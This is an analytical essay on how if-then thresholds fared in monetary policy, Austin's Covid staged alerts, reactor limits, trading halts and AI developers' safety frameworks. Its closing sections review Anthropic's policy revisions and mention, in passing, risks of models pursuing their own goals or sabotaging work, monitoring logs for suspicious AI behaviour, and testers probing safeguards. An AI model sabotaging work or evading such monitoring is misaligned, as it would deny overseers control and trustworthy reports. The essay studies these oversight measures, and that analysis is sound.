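| Indicator | Unemployment will go on reflecting idle labour | Spread will go on reflecting harm | Temperatures and working equipment will go on reflecting the plant's ability to survive an accident | A falling index will go on reflecting a shortage of buyers |
| Level | Wages and inflation at 6.5 or 7 percent unemployment | Patients and tracing work at a given incidence | Heat and pressure in the containment after an accident | How far prices fall before buyers run out |
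| Condition itself | Projected inflation in 2012 and 2013; inflation "on track" to exceed 2 percent in 2020 | None in the WHO phases or the German brake | None in fixed limits; estimated core-damage risk in calculated deadlines | None |
| Time needed to act | Months or years before a rate change affects prices | Days to close schools, about five months to make vaccine | Seconds for an automatic shutdown, hours or days for a repair | About a second |
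| Action that follows | Low rates will encourage spending | Closures will slow infections | Shutting down is safer than running on | A pause will let buyers return |

People who write a rule can keep forecasts out of its condition by using something already measured, and outside central banking they mostly did. They still have to rely on predictions to set the threshold's level, because they need a reason to choose one number over another.

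### The date nobody needed

The argument that thresholds don't depend on forecasts is strongest for sudden events. A three-day deadline for repairing a diesel generator makes as much sense if the generator breaks tomorrow as if it breaks in ten years. Brady's committee could recommend trading halts without predicting when the next crash would come.

Central banks are a harder test, because the Fed and the Bank of England both published badly wrong forecasts of when their thresholds would be met. Neither bank had to break its promise as a result, which is good evidence that the thresholds didn't depend on forecasts. Forecasts did matter where preparation was slow, since governments ordering vaccine in 2009 had to guess what the pandemic would look like months later.

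A date-based promise also needs a conditional prediction, as defenders of thresholds can point out. A central bank that promises low rates until mid-2015 is predicting both when the economy will recover and what it will need by then. A threshold removes the first prediction and adds none. But it still requires more prediction than making no promise. A committee that makes no promise can wait until unemployment reaches 6.5 percent, then look at wages and hiring to decide what the figure means, while one that adopts a threshold has to make at least part of that judgement in advance.

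### What the number will mean

The opposing argument is that a threshold still depends on a forecast, only a less visible one, because choosing a level means assuming what conditions will be like when the indicator reaches it. Three such assumptions failed, though none was about a date. The Fed assumed that it would be nearly ready to raise rates when unemployment reached 6.5 percent. Influenza planners assumed that a virus spreading in two regions would be deadly. German politicians used infections to estimate hospital demand until vaccination changed how many infected people needed a bed.

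Reactor limits have a better record, partly because no accident has tested the ones at Millstone or Turkey Point. The predictions behind them are also more reliable, because the way water carries heat does not change when people hear about the limit. Engineers can test a heat exchanger every two weeks and a diesel generator every month, and they have decades of results from many plants. When the NRC raised the limit at Turkey Point, it could check how much cleaner the heat exchanger tubes had to be to make up for four extra degrees.

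Predictions about unemployment rely on a statistical relation between unemployment and inflation, estimated from a few decades of one country's history. That relation had been unstable. Clarida (2021), in *The Federal Reserve's New Framework and Outcome-Based Forward Guidance*, reported that the Fed committee's median estimate of the unemployment rate consistent with 2 percent inflation fell from 5.5 percent in January 2012 to 4 percent by March 2021. The 6.5 percent threshold was one point above full employment by the earlier estimate and two and a half points above it by the later one. Some of the revision may reflect real changes in the labour market after 2012 rather than a mistake at the time, and the two are hard to separate.

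Clarida's remedy was to react to inflation itself instead of forecasts, but the case for it still relied on a model. In simulations Clarida presented, a central bank's interest rate was stuck near zero 38 percent of the time under a standard rule. When the bank instead kept its rate near zero until inflation had averaged its target for a year, the rate was stuck there 15 percent of the time, and the bank's combined misses on inflation and output were about half as large. The simulations used the Fed's main model of the economy and assumed that the public's expectations matched the model.

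English and Sack argue that the Fed implicitly assumed the conditions of the decade after the financial crisis would continue. In effect, it replaced a forecast of which unemployment rate would cause inflation with a forecast that inflation would rise slowly enough to deal with once it was visible.

Thresholds for trading halts aren't based on physical laws either, but exchanges can consult a long daily record of price falls. Such records become outdated, as South Korea's frequent sidecar halts suggest. A weak prediction may still be good enough when a mistaken halt lasts only fifteen minutes.

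### How early is early enough?

The margin in the tyre example, r × L, assumes steady wear. Setting a margin for an epidemic is harder because infections multiply instead of growing by a steady amount.

Suppose that harm begins when the indicator reaches D, that the indicator doubles every d days, and that protection takes L days to work. If officials act when the indicator is at x, it will double L/d more times before the protection takes hold, and reach x × 2^(L/d). To keep that from exceeding D, they must act at:

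x = D × 2^(−L/d)

Suppose a city has 1,000 hospital beds for Covid-19 patients, and a lockdown takes 14 days to stop the number of patients from growing. If that number doubles every 7 days, it will double twice more before the growth stops, so the city must lock down by the time it has 250 patients. If it doubles every 3.5 days, it will double four times, so the city must lock down by about 63 patients.

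Halving the doubling time squares the fraction, from 1/4 to 1/16, so modest errors in estimating growth lead to large errors in the threshold. A city that set its threshold at 250 patients and then faced the faster epidemic would have 4,000 patients when the lockdown took effect. If it had chosen 63 and faced the slower one, it would peak at about 250 patients, having locked down two weeks earlier than necessary.

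Anyone who sets a threshold with no slack is therefore forecasting growth over the next L days. Adding slack replaces the forecast with an upper limit on plausible growth, which is easier to defend but causes more false alarms.

L also includes delays in measurement. Hospitals often report a seven-day average to smooth out weekends. When the number doubles every 7 days, the average lags by about three days, so it is only about 190 when the true figure is 250. In an early model of the area around Austin, Texas, described in *Impact of Social Distancing Measures on Coronavirus Disease Healthcare Demand*, starting social distancing two weeks later brought the peak forward by four weeks and caused a shortage of intensive care beds.

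For a trading halt, L is so short that an exchange can set its threshold almost at the danger point. For interest rates, L is very long, and the Fed's 2020 guidance made no allowance for it. In December 2021, most of the committee thought the employment condition could be met relatively soon. Romer and Romer point out that a rate rise could not have noticeably affected the economy by then. The committee would also need at least several meetings to raise the rate by the 2.5 points needed to reach the level it considered normal, so waiting for the condition to be met made it certain to act late.

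### Thresholds computed from a model

In spring 2020, Austin's mayor and the county judge, who heads the county government, asked researchers to work out when the city should lock down again. *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges* (Duque, Morton and colleagues, 2020) sets out their method and its assumptions. The researchers simulated an epidemic among ten groups of residents, divided by age and medical risk, and fitted the simulation to local hospital data from 13 March to 16 April. From May, the simulated city could be in a relaxed state, where the virus spread 40 percent less easily than before the pandemic closures, or in lockdown, where it spread 90 percent less easily.

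The researchers then searched for the thresholds that would produce the fewest expected days of lockdown up to September 2021, with at most a 1 percent chance of filling the area's roughly 3,240 available beds. They chose hospital admissions as the indicator because confirmed cases depended on how many tests were available, and deaths came too late.

The best rule was to lock down when the seven-day average of daily admissions passed 80 through the end of September 2020, or 215 after that. The city could reopen once the average was back below the threshold and patients filled less than 60 percent of the beds. This rule led to an average of 135 days of lockdown, compared with 555 under a continuous lockdown. An arbitrary threshold of 50 also protected the hospitals but required more than 150 extra days of lockdown.

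The calculation included beds and days of lockdown but not deaths. Its best rule led to nearly 3,000 expected deaths, compared with 81 under permanent lockdown. The calculation also assumed that the most vulnerable residents would cut their risk of infection by 95 percent. If they cut it by only 80 percent, the best thresholds dropped to 30 and 110, lockdown increased to 346 days, and expected deaths rose to about 6,500. The thresholds depended much less on how carefully everyone else behaved between lockdowns.

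The city turned this work into a chart of five stages. Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021), in *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*, later refined the model to protect intensive care, which would run out of beds before the ordinary wards did. Their version had four stages, with thresholds at 10, 20 and 120 admissions a day. Each day in a stage counted as ten times more costly than a day in the stage below, and intensive care had to stay within its 331 beds in at least 95 percent of simulations. They compared the result with other rules:

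| Rule | Median days in the strictest stage | Chance of running out of intensive care beds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best four-stage rule | 14 | 2.7 percent |
| Best two-stage rule | 65 | 1.7 percent |
| Four-stage rule designed to protect all hospital beds | 0 | 20 percent |
| Rule based on France's, using the share of intensive care beds in use | 39 | 38 percent |
| Rule from Harvard researchers, using new cases | 42 | 0 percent |

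The researchers tested every rule in the same model they had used to choose their own, which favours theirs. But the French-style rule probably does perform poorly, because intensive care beds fill late in a wave.

### How Austin's thresholds performed

Duque and colleagues thought such thresholds "should guide rather than dictate policy", and city officials used them that way. The chart at first had Stage 5, the strictest, start at an average of 70 admissions. On 30 June 2020, with the average at 55 and climbing, the city replaced the 70 with a range of 70 to 123. Pagano (2020) reported in *City revises Covid-19 guidelines chart* that a faster rise would trigger Stage 5 nearer the lower end. The threshold now depended on how fast admissions were growing, which brought the formula's d into the rule.

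A week later the average reached 74.8. Mark Escott, the city's health authority, told county commissioners that inaccurate data entry had probably caused the jump, according to the local television station KVUE. On 15 July the average was still 71.1 and the city was still in Stage 4, according to Community Impact's *Travis County sees 572 new coronavirus cases* (2020). By 19 August the average had dropped to 29, well below the Stage 4 threshold of 40, but Escott kept the city in Stage 4 because too many tests were coming back positive and schools were about to reopen (Fox 7 Austin's *Austin Public Health moves away from COVID hospital admissions as key indicator*). The model had suggested that admissions would pass 80 in mid-June, so its timing was wrong by weeks. The error did no harm, as advocates of thresholds would expect.

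In October 2020, hospitals cut their estimate of intensive care beds for Covid-19 patients from 331 to 200, because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. In the formula, a fall in D lowers the threshold in proportion. The researchers recalculated and found that the two strictest stages should start earlier. The city kept the change quiet until admissions began to rise, because it feared the change would undermine public trust.

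Austin moved to its strictest stage on 23 December, and the number of intensive care patients peaked at just under 200 on 12 January. Yang and colleagues credit the move with preventing an overflow, but Yang's co-authors include Escott and the mayor, Steve Adler, and nobody knows what residents would have done without the announcement. Yang and colleagues also note that the county had 73 Covid-19 deaths per 100,000 people by March 2021, against 161 across Texas, though differences in age and income could account for much of that gap. The evidence for updating the number of beds is stronger. If thresholds calculated for 331 beds had delayed the move, even a slightly higher peak would have exceeded the 200 beds that existed.

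The system did worse against the Delta variant in the summer of 2021. By then Stage 5 started at 50 to 90 admissions, again depending on the rate of increase. KUT (2021), the local public radio station, reported that the average reached 50 on 30 July. The city declared Stage 5 several days later. According to City of Austin figures, intensive care patients rose from 24 on 4 July to 161 on 4 August, doubling about every 11 days. With 200 beds and a response that takes 14 days to work, the formula gives a threshold of about 85 patients, which the city had passed in late July.

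The response was also weaker than the one in the model. In the simulations, the strictest stage was a shelter-in-place order that cut transmission by 78 percent. In August 2021, Stage 5 consisted of recommendations, such as that everyone wear masks and unvaccinated people stay home.

Average admissions peaked at 83.6 on 11 August, too soon after the declaration for it to be the main cause of the decline that followed. By 17 September they had fallen to 52.3, close to the level at which the city could relax to Stage 4. But intensive care units had 223 Covid-19 patients and staff for only 200, according to Community Impact's *Austin ICUs remain crowded with COVID-19 patients, delaying some critical care* (2021). At one point that week, over 20 patients from surrounding counties were waiting for a transfer, some with strokes or heart attacks.

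This was partly because Delta patients stayed longer. The number of patients in intensive care is roughly the number who arrive each day times the average stay in days. With 15 arrivals a day, a 10-day stay means 150 patients and a 14-day stay means 210. The indicator, admissions, was accurate throughout, but the same number of admissions now filled more beds.

That November, *Projections for Austin's COVID-19 Staged Alert System* (Arslan, Morton and colleagues, 2021) tested the thresholds again with Delta in the model. In 21 percent of simulations, the city relaxed to its lowest stage before the end of the year, and a surge that could threaten intensive care followed every time. When the researchers also required fewer than 5 new cases a week per 100,000 people before relaxing that far, none of the 300 simulations produced such a surge. They also simulated hypothetical variants that spread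 faster than Delta and were just as severe. Omicron, which scientists in southern Africa reported a week later, spread faster than Delta but was less severe, a combination the researchers had not simulated.

Austin's experience supports computing thresholds openly, because the researchers could see which assumption had changed and recalculate. They had to do so often, since over eighteen months the number of beds, the length of stay and the strength of the response all differed from the model's assumptions.

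### Reacting to forecasts or to outcomes

Economists have studied a more general version of this choice. A central bank can set its interest rate according to current inflation and output, or according to forecasts of them. Forecasts ought to help, because rate changes work slowly. If the price of imported oil jumps, a bank that uses forecasts can respond at once instead of waiting for other prices to rise. It can also use forecasts to distinguish temporary shocks from lasting ones.

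In *The Performance of Forecast-Based Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, Levin, Wieland and Williams (2001) used five models of the US economy to measure how much forecasts improve monetary policy rules. In the four more detailed models, an interest rate change had its largest effect on output after one to four quarters and on inflation after three to nine. They found the best rule of each type in each model, judged by how much inflation and output varied.

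The forecasts helped little. They reduced the loss by 20 percent in one case, a simple model in which the bank cared only about inflation, and by 10 percent or less in every other case. The best rules used forecasts no more than a year ahead. Current output and average inflation over the past year contained most of the useful information about future conditions.

Levin and colleagues then tested what happens if the bank has the wrong model of the economy by running the best rule from one model in another. Rules that reacted to a short-range inflation forecast and to output performed fairly well, but rules that reacted only to forecast inflation often performed very badly. Some produced losses more than 150 percent above those of the best outcome-based rule, and others meant that people's expectations alone could cause swings in the economy. Levin and colleagues recommended a rule that responds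 to forecast inflation one year ahead and the current output gap.

The outcome-based rules in the study change the interest rate a little every quarter, as soon as inflation or output moves, so these results don't clearly support the Fed's decision in 2020 to wait for outcomes. The Fed's guidance kept the rate near zero until employment and inflation had both reached the Fed's goals. Reacting to outcomes would not by itself have made the Fed so late. The balanced-approach rule also reacts to current figures, and by early 2022 it prescribed a much higher rate than the Fed's.

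Another limit of the study is that it assumes the bank knows the output gap as it happens. In practice, estimates of the gap can be wrong for years. This matters for thresholds because even a bank that looks only at the present is reacting to a forecast of sorts.

Researchers still disagree about which part of the 2020 approach slowed the Fed. Cardamone, Consolvo and colleagues (2025) estimated how the Fed's interest rate responded to the economy before and after 2020. They found that the Fed had switched from reacting to current inflation to reacting strongly to average inflation, which in their model delays the response to a large surge in demand. Romer and Romer concluded instead that average inflation targeting played little part. Their conclusion is more convincing because it draws on the committee's own explanations.

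The Romers favour improving bad forecasts over disregarding them. The Fed has moved some way towards that view. When it dropped the word "shortfalls" in August 2025, Powell said the Fed had never meant to "permanently forswear preemption", according to Brookings' *The Fed does listen*.

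## How have AI developers' capability thresholds fared?

In September 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to stop training and deploying more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew that promise in February 2026. In November 2026, it told investors that it had met its capability threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Under the revised policy, meeting the threshold committed it to a list of safety projects but not to a pause.

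### The promise of 2023

Anthropic was the first AI developer to publish a framework of if-then commitments, which it called the Responsible Scaling Policy. It had revised the policy eight times by July 2026, so it has the longest public record of such commitments in AI. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

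Anthropic's policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 was a stricter set for models that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic left the levels above ASL-3 largely undefined and hoped to specify them later. If a model was about to reach the next capability threshold and the matching safeguards weren't ready, the company would pause.

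The promise had an exception in a footnote. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic only had to find that another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic could test a model only periodically, and the model might gain a dangerous ability between tests, so the company tracked effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by gains in efficiency. A model trained with 3 times the computing power, using methods 3 times as efficient, has 9 times the effective compute. Anthropic committed to testing again whenever effective compute had grown 4-fold, or after three months of other improvements. It also committed to designing tests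 that would give a warning while a model was still a 6-fold increase in effective compute away from the threshold.

A model that only just avoids the warning will have grown at most 4-fold by the next test, so it would have to grow another 1.5-fold to reach the threshold. This is the same kind of margin as in the tyre example, except that growth multiplies.

To build such a margin, Anthropic had to predict what a model could do with 6 times the effective compute. In an October 2024 note that is still on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the margin, because its methods could not predict this confidently. It had also finished one round of tests three days late and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that none of these lapses had made its models meaningfully less safe.

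### Revisions in 2024 and 2025

The second version dropped the 6-fold margin. Anthropic also extended the testing interval for other improvements from three months to six, because teams had been rushing their tests to meet the deadline. Instead of fixing its tests in advance, it required itself to make a positive case that each model was far enough from each threshold. If the case failed, the model would need stronger safeguards, so the burden of proof was on the company. But outsiders can check a score on a published test far more easily than they can judge a company's argument about its own model.

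The 2023 policy also automatically required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that could copy itself and survive without human help. In the terms used for central banks, the second version turned this trigger into a threshold, which would prompt only more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original trigger while it was still working out what the threats were, and that it no longer thought this ability justified ASL-3.

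In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help a moderately resourced state develop weapons, and split its AI research threshold in two. The lower one, AI R&D-4, would be reached by a model that could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The company also dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.

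### May 2025: safeguards without proof

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under ASL-3 safeguards. It could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but it had not established that the model had done so. The safeguards included classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and answers for weapons-related content, and tighter security around the model's weights.

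This is the clearest case in which an if-then commitment changed what an AI developer did. In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says that having to comply pushed it to build more accurate classifiers, and that it could put the whole ASL-3 standard in place at reasonable cost. The company also acted early, as Karnofsky had wanted, while it was still unsure whether its model had crossed the threshold.

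Anthropic remains unsure how much biological risk its models pose. They pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity." It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available.

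On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security half of its ASL-3 standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee intent on theft. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the biological threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and few employees could steal one. That argument is plausible for biology, but the company relaxed the requirement just before it took effect, and outsiders could not tell whether the protection was unnecessary or merely not ready. Unlike a reactor owner, Anthropic did not need an outside regulator's consent to make the change.

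### What version 3.0 removed and added

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy. The previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), opened by describing "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that language and the ladder of future safety levels. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards it already had.

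The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, security strong enough to protect model weights from state-backed thieves used to be a future obligation for Anthropic. It is now an industry recommendation, and Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

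Anthropic replaced the pause with a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap sets public goals that the company grades itself on and says are not "hard commitments". The Risk Reports, due every three to six months, must describe the dangers of its models, including some it uses only internally, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals posing similar risks anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

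A pause survives only in certain conditions, which depend on competitors as well as on Anthropic's own model. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the AI research threshold:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.
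- If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

Most of the time, none of the conditions for a delay is likely to hold. Rivals are usually close behind, and some won't have strong safeguards or won't reveal enough for Anthropic to tell whether they do. The company adds that it may pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so.

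Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. Its tests couldn't show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, so they made a weak case for others to act. Governments had moved slowly and shifted their focus to competitiveness. And a company could not meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cites a RAND study of model security, according to which the strongest standard is "currently not possible" and meeting it would probably require help from national security agencies. The company says it could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

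These reasons rest on Anthropic's prediction that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". The original commitment rested on a different prediction, that models above a certain ability are dangerous without certain safeguards. Anthropic did not withdraw that prediction when it added the one about what competitors would do during a pause.

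### Broken promise or correction?

Critics think Anthropic withdrew a promise when it became burdensome to keep. Williams and Freund report complaints that the company let people believe the pause commitment was binding and never corrected them. Some critics also reject Anthropic's description of the old policy as containing only "implied" commitments. The wording of version 2.2 supports them, since its first sentence made an unqualified public commitment and the exception appeared only in a footnote.

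Critics have a more specific complaint about the AI research threshold. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross AI R&D-4, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgements than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make a full case that it had reduced the risk of models pursuing their own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy replaced AI R&D-4 with a much higher threshold, close to the old upper one. Anthropic still did much of the required work by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, but it had removed the obligation before finding that it applied.

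Defenders say the company corrected a rule that would have worked badly. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wanted the original policies to act as forcing functions, meaning that a company would hurry to build safeguards because its own rules blocked its next model without them. This worked for the ASL-3 safeguards, which were hard but feasible to build. When nobody can build a safeguard yet, the same rule gives the company a reason not to admit that its model has crossed the threshold. Defenders argue that an honest report of high risk is worth more than a promise that encourages a company to report low risk.

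Williams and Freund were critical at first but ended up mildly in favour. They set out three options for a company that can't meet its own standard. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise on paper and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to play down how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise, say why and become more open about risk. They prefer the last option, partly because they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

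They still see real losses. Breaking an explicit promise would have brought scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, and a pause would have shown publicly that Anthropic thought the danger was serious. A report in which Anthropic admits high risk and justifies carrying on will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without becoming more transparent. They think that if the real problem is collective, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it had.

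Critics are right that Anthropic made a promise and withdrew it before it came due. Anthropic is right that it did so openly, in advance, and with reasons that anyone can dispute, which is better than discovering an exception on the day a model crosses the threshold. The weakest part of its defence is that it removed the unconditional pause at every level, not only those where the safeguards were impossible.

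### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind issued a third version that September. By then, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had reached similar positions on competitors, although Anthropic's change drew the most attention.

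| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons | The model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale |
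| Margin between tests | No fixed number; the company judges how close a model is | Quick automated tests flag models for deeper study | An "alert threshold" meant to warn before a model could cross the real one by the next test |
| If a competitor goes ahead | Delays only in the scenarios above | May lower its safeguards, under conditions | Its adoption of some safeguards may depend on whether others adopt them |

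All three biological thresholds are weakened by a word such as "significantly", "meaningful" or "severe" that someone at the company has to interpret. OpenAI's has the most definite baseline, since "compared with 2021" stops the threshold from rising as people get used to better AI. Of OpenAI's two levels, "High" requires adequate safeguards before a model is released, and "Critical" requires them during development too.

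OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all began by timing tests with a fixed multiple of effective compute, which was 2-fold for OpenAI, 6-fold for Google DeepMind and 4-fold for Anthropic. All three have since moved towards judgement. Google DeepMind has an alert threshold that most resembles Anthropic's old 6-fold margin, and says it may adjust the alert or test more often if progress speeds up. Companies can still act on doubt without a fixed margin. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm.

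OpenAI's competitor clause is the most demanding as written. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if it announces the change, judges that overall risk won't rise meaningfully, and stays more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind treats some safeguards as recommendations for the industry, because protecting one company's weights does little good if a similar model is easy to steal elsewhere. All three policies now make a company's duty depend on a second condition that it can't control and often can't observe.

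Legislators have mostly chosen an indicator that is easier to measure, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU AI Act, the authorities presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, though its developer can try to rebut this. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models above 10²⁶. Anyone with access to the training records can check the count, and a developer knows roughly what it will be before training starts. But the count doesn't measure what a model can do, so a fixed threshold becomes less informative as training methods improve. The European Commission can therefore amend the EU threshold through a delegated act, which the Parliament or the Council can block. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, but only the legislature can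 make them. A US federal reporting rule at 10²⁶ operations lasted about 15 months, from President Biden's order of October 2023 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### The threshold for faster research

Anthropic's remaining threshold for AI research concerns the speed of progress. It is met if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at double its normal pace, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research.

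"Double" means that one year brings as much progress as two years would have at the old pace. If effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, doubling the pace means it grows 81-fold (9 × 9). The new pace is compared both with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest it has seen, over at least three model generations, without such help.

Anthropic has had to rewrite this definition repeatedly. In February 2026, a model met the threshold if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers asked whether this meant doubling researchers' productivity, and in April the company clarified that it did not, because doubling the input to research need not double the output. In July it excluded cases where progress is steady or slowing but would be far slower without AI, since it wanted to detect the start of a self-reinforcing process.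 Anthropic said the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, the nonprofit that first proposed such policies, examined the unredacted version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted report's own figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is surely smaller than the error in any such estimate, so a rule that depends on it can't give a clear answer.

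Outsiders can't settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. According to METR, much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

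Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and its SEC filings show that its view changed in about two weeks. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 9 November it wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, did not appear to have met the threshold. The next day it said it had determined that the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

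The two statements are consistent because the policy lets Anthropic count a doubling it expects as well as one it observes. The condition therefore includes a forecast, as the Fed's did with projected inflation. This is sensible because benchmarks show faster research only after the research is done, so a company that waits for them will act too late. But the public cannot see the forecast or which future models it covers.

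Meeting the threshold called for the projects in Anthropic's plan. These include ambitious security research, central records of all critical AI development (searched by AI systems for suspicious behaviour), systematic checks of the models' goals, and internal testers who are better at defeating its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to do the same. Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report when the report covers a "highly capable" model and omits important information. It was unclear whether that duty had begun, because Anthropic had declared that its rate of progress met the threshold but that its newest model did not. The company said it was still evaluating the implications.

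### A delay set by the calendar

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that safety work needed time to catch up with AI's abilities. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) appeared on 30 November, less than three weeks after the filing. In it he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. He also announced that the company would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

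Neither measure depends on a capability threshold. The 14-day wait begins when training ends and lasts the same time however capable or dangerous the model turns out to be. The six-week delay is tied to a date rather than a condition, although ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei did not say what would satisfy the company.

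*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei explains the delay, writing that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security "than we had at that time". No incident had prompted the decision. Nine months after Anthropic removed its commitment to pause when safeguards lagged, it had chosen to do roughly that. This is some evidence for the defenders, who said that the company would still act without the rule. It is weaker evidence than a kept promise, because nobody outside the company can check whether the standard was met, and one reader of the post asked whether the company might have reached a natural break between training runs.

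Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, as Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and other journalists reported. The company gave no number for how much the classifiers must improve. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that the company was moving more than 100 further staff to safety and security work, including several senior leaders of its capabilities research.

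Estimates of how far the two calendar measures delay AI progress depend on modelling. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because research continues meanwhile. The 14-day wait has a larger effect if the company keeps it up while AI is speeding up its own development, since it slows every round in which one model helps build the next. Lifland's median estimates for this wait are a delay of about two weeks for full automation of AI research and four weeks for automation of nearly all office work.

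Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Amodei's offer of a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the offer to slowing down to 85. He supposes that six generations of Claude might separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of capability, in which case a wait for each generation would add 12 weeks in total. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a small first step. He opposes stopping altogether because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

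He wants a law to go further, with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen, and a government power to block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Someone other than the developer would decide when a threshold is crossed. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. He supports a power to block dangerous models but would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, because he expects any decision about whether a particular model is safe enough to be a contested judgement call.

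## What do the revisions elsewhere suggest for AI commitments?

Nearly every threshold in the four fields eventually changed, so anyone who writes a commitment for AI should expect to revise it. Some thresholds changed because the indicator no longer meant what it once had, and others because they were close to being crossed and the people bound by them did not want the consequence. Others changed because they had taken effect over a mild event or left a bigger margin than anyone needed. The American rule on trading halts changed in 2012 because the old version had not halted trading during the flash crash.

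| Case | Cause | Who revised | Outside approval needed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank of England drops 7 percent unemployment, 2014 | Indicator changed meaning | Its rate-setting committee | No |
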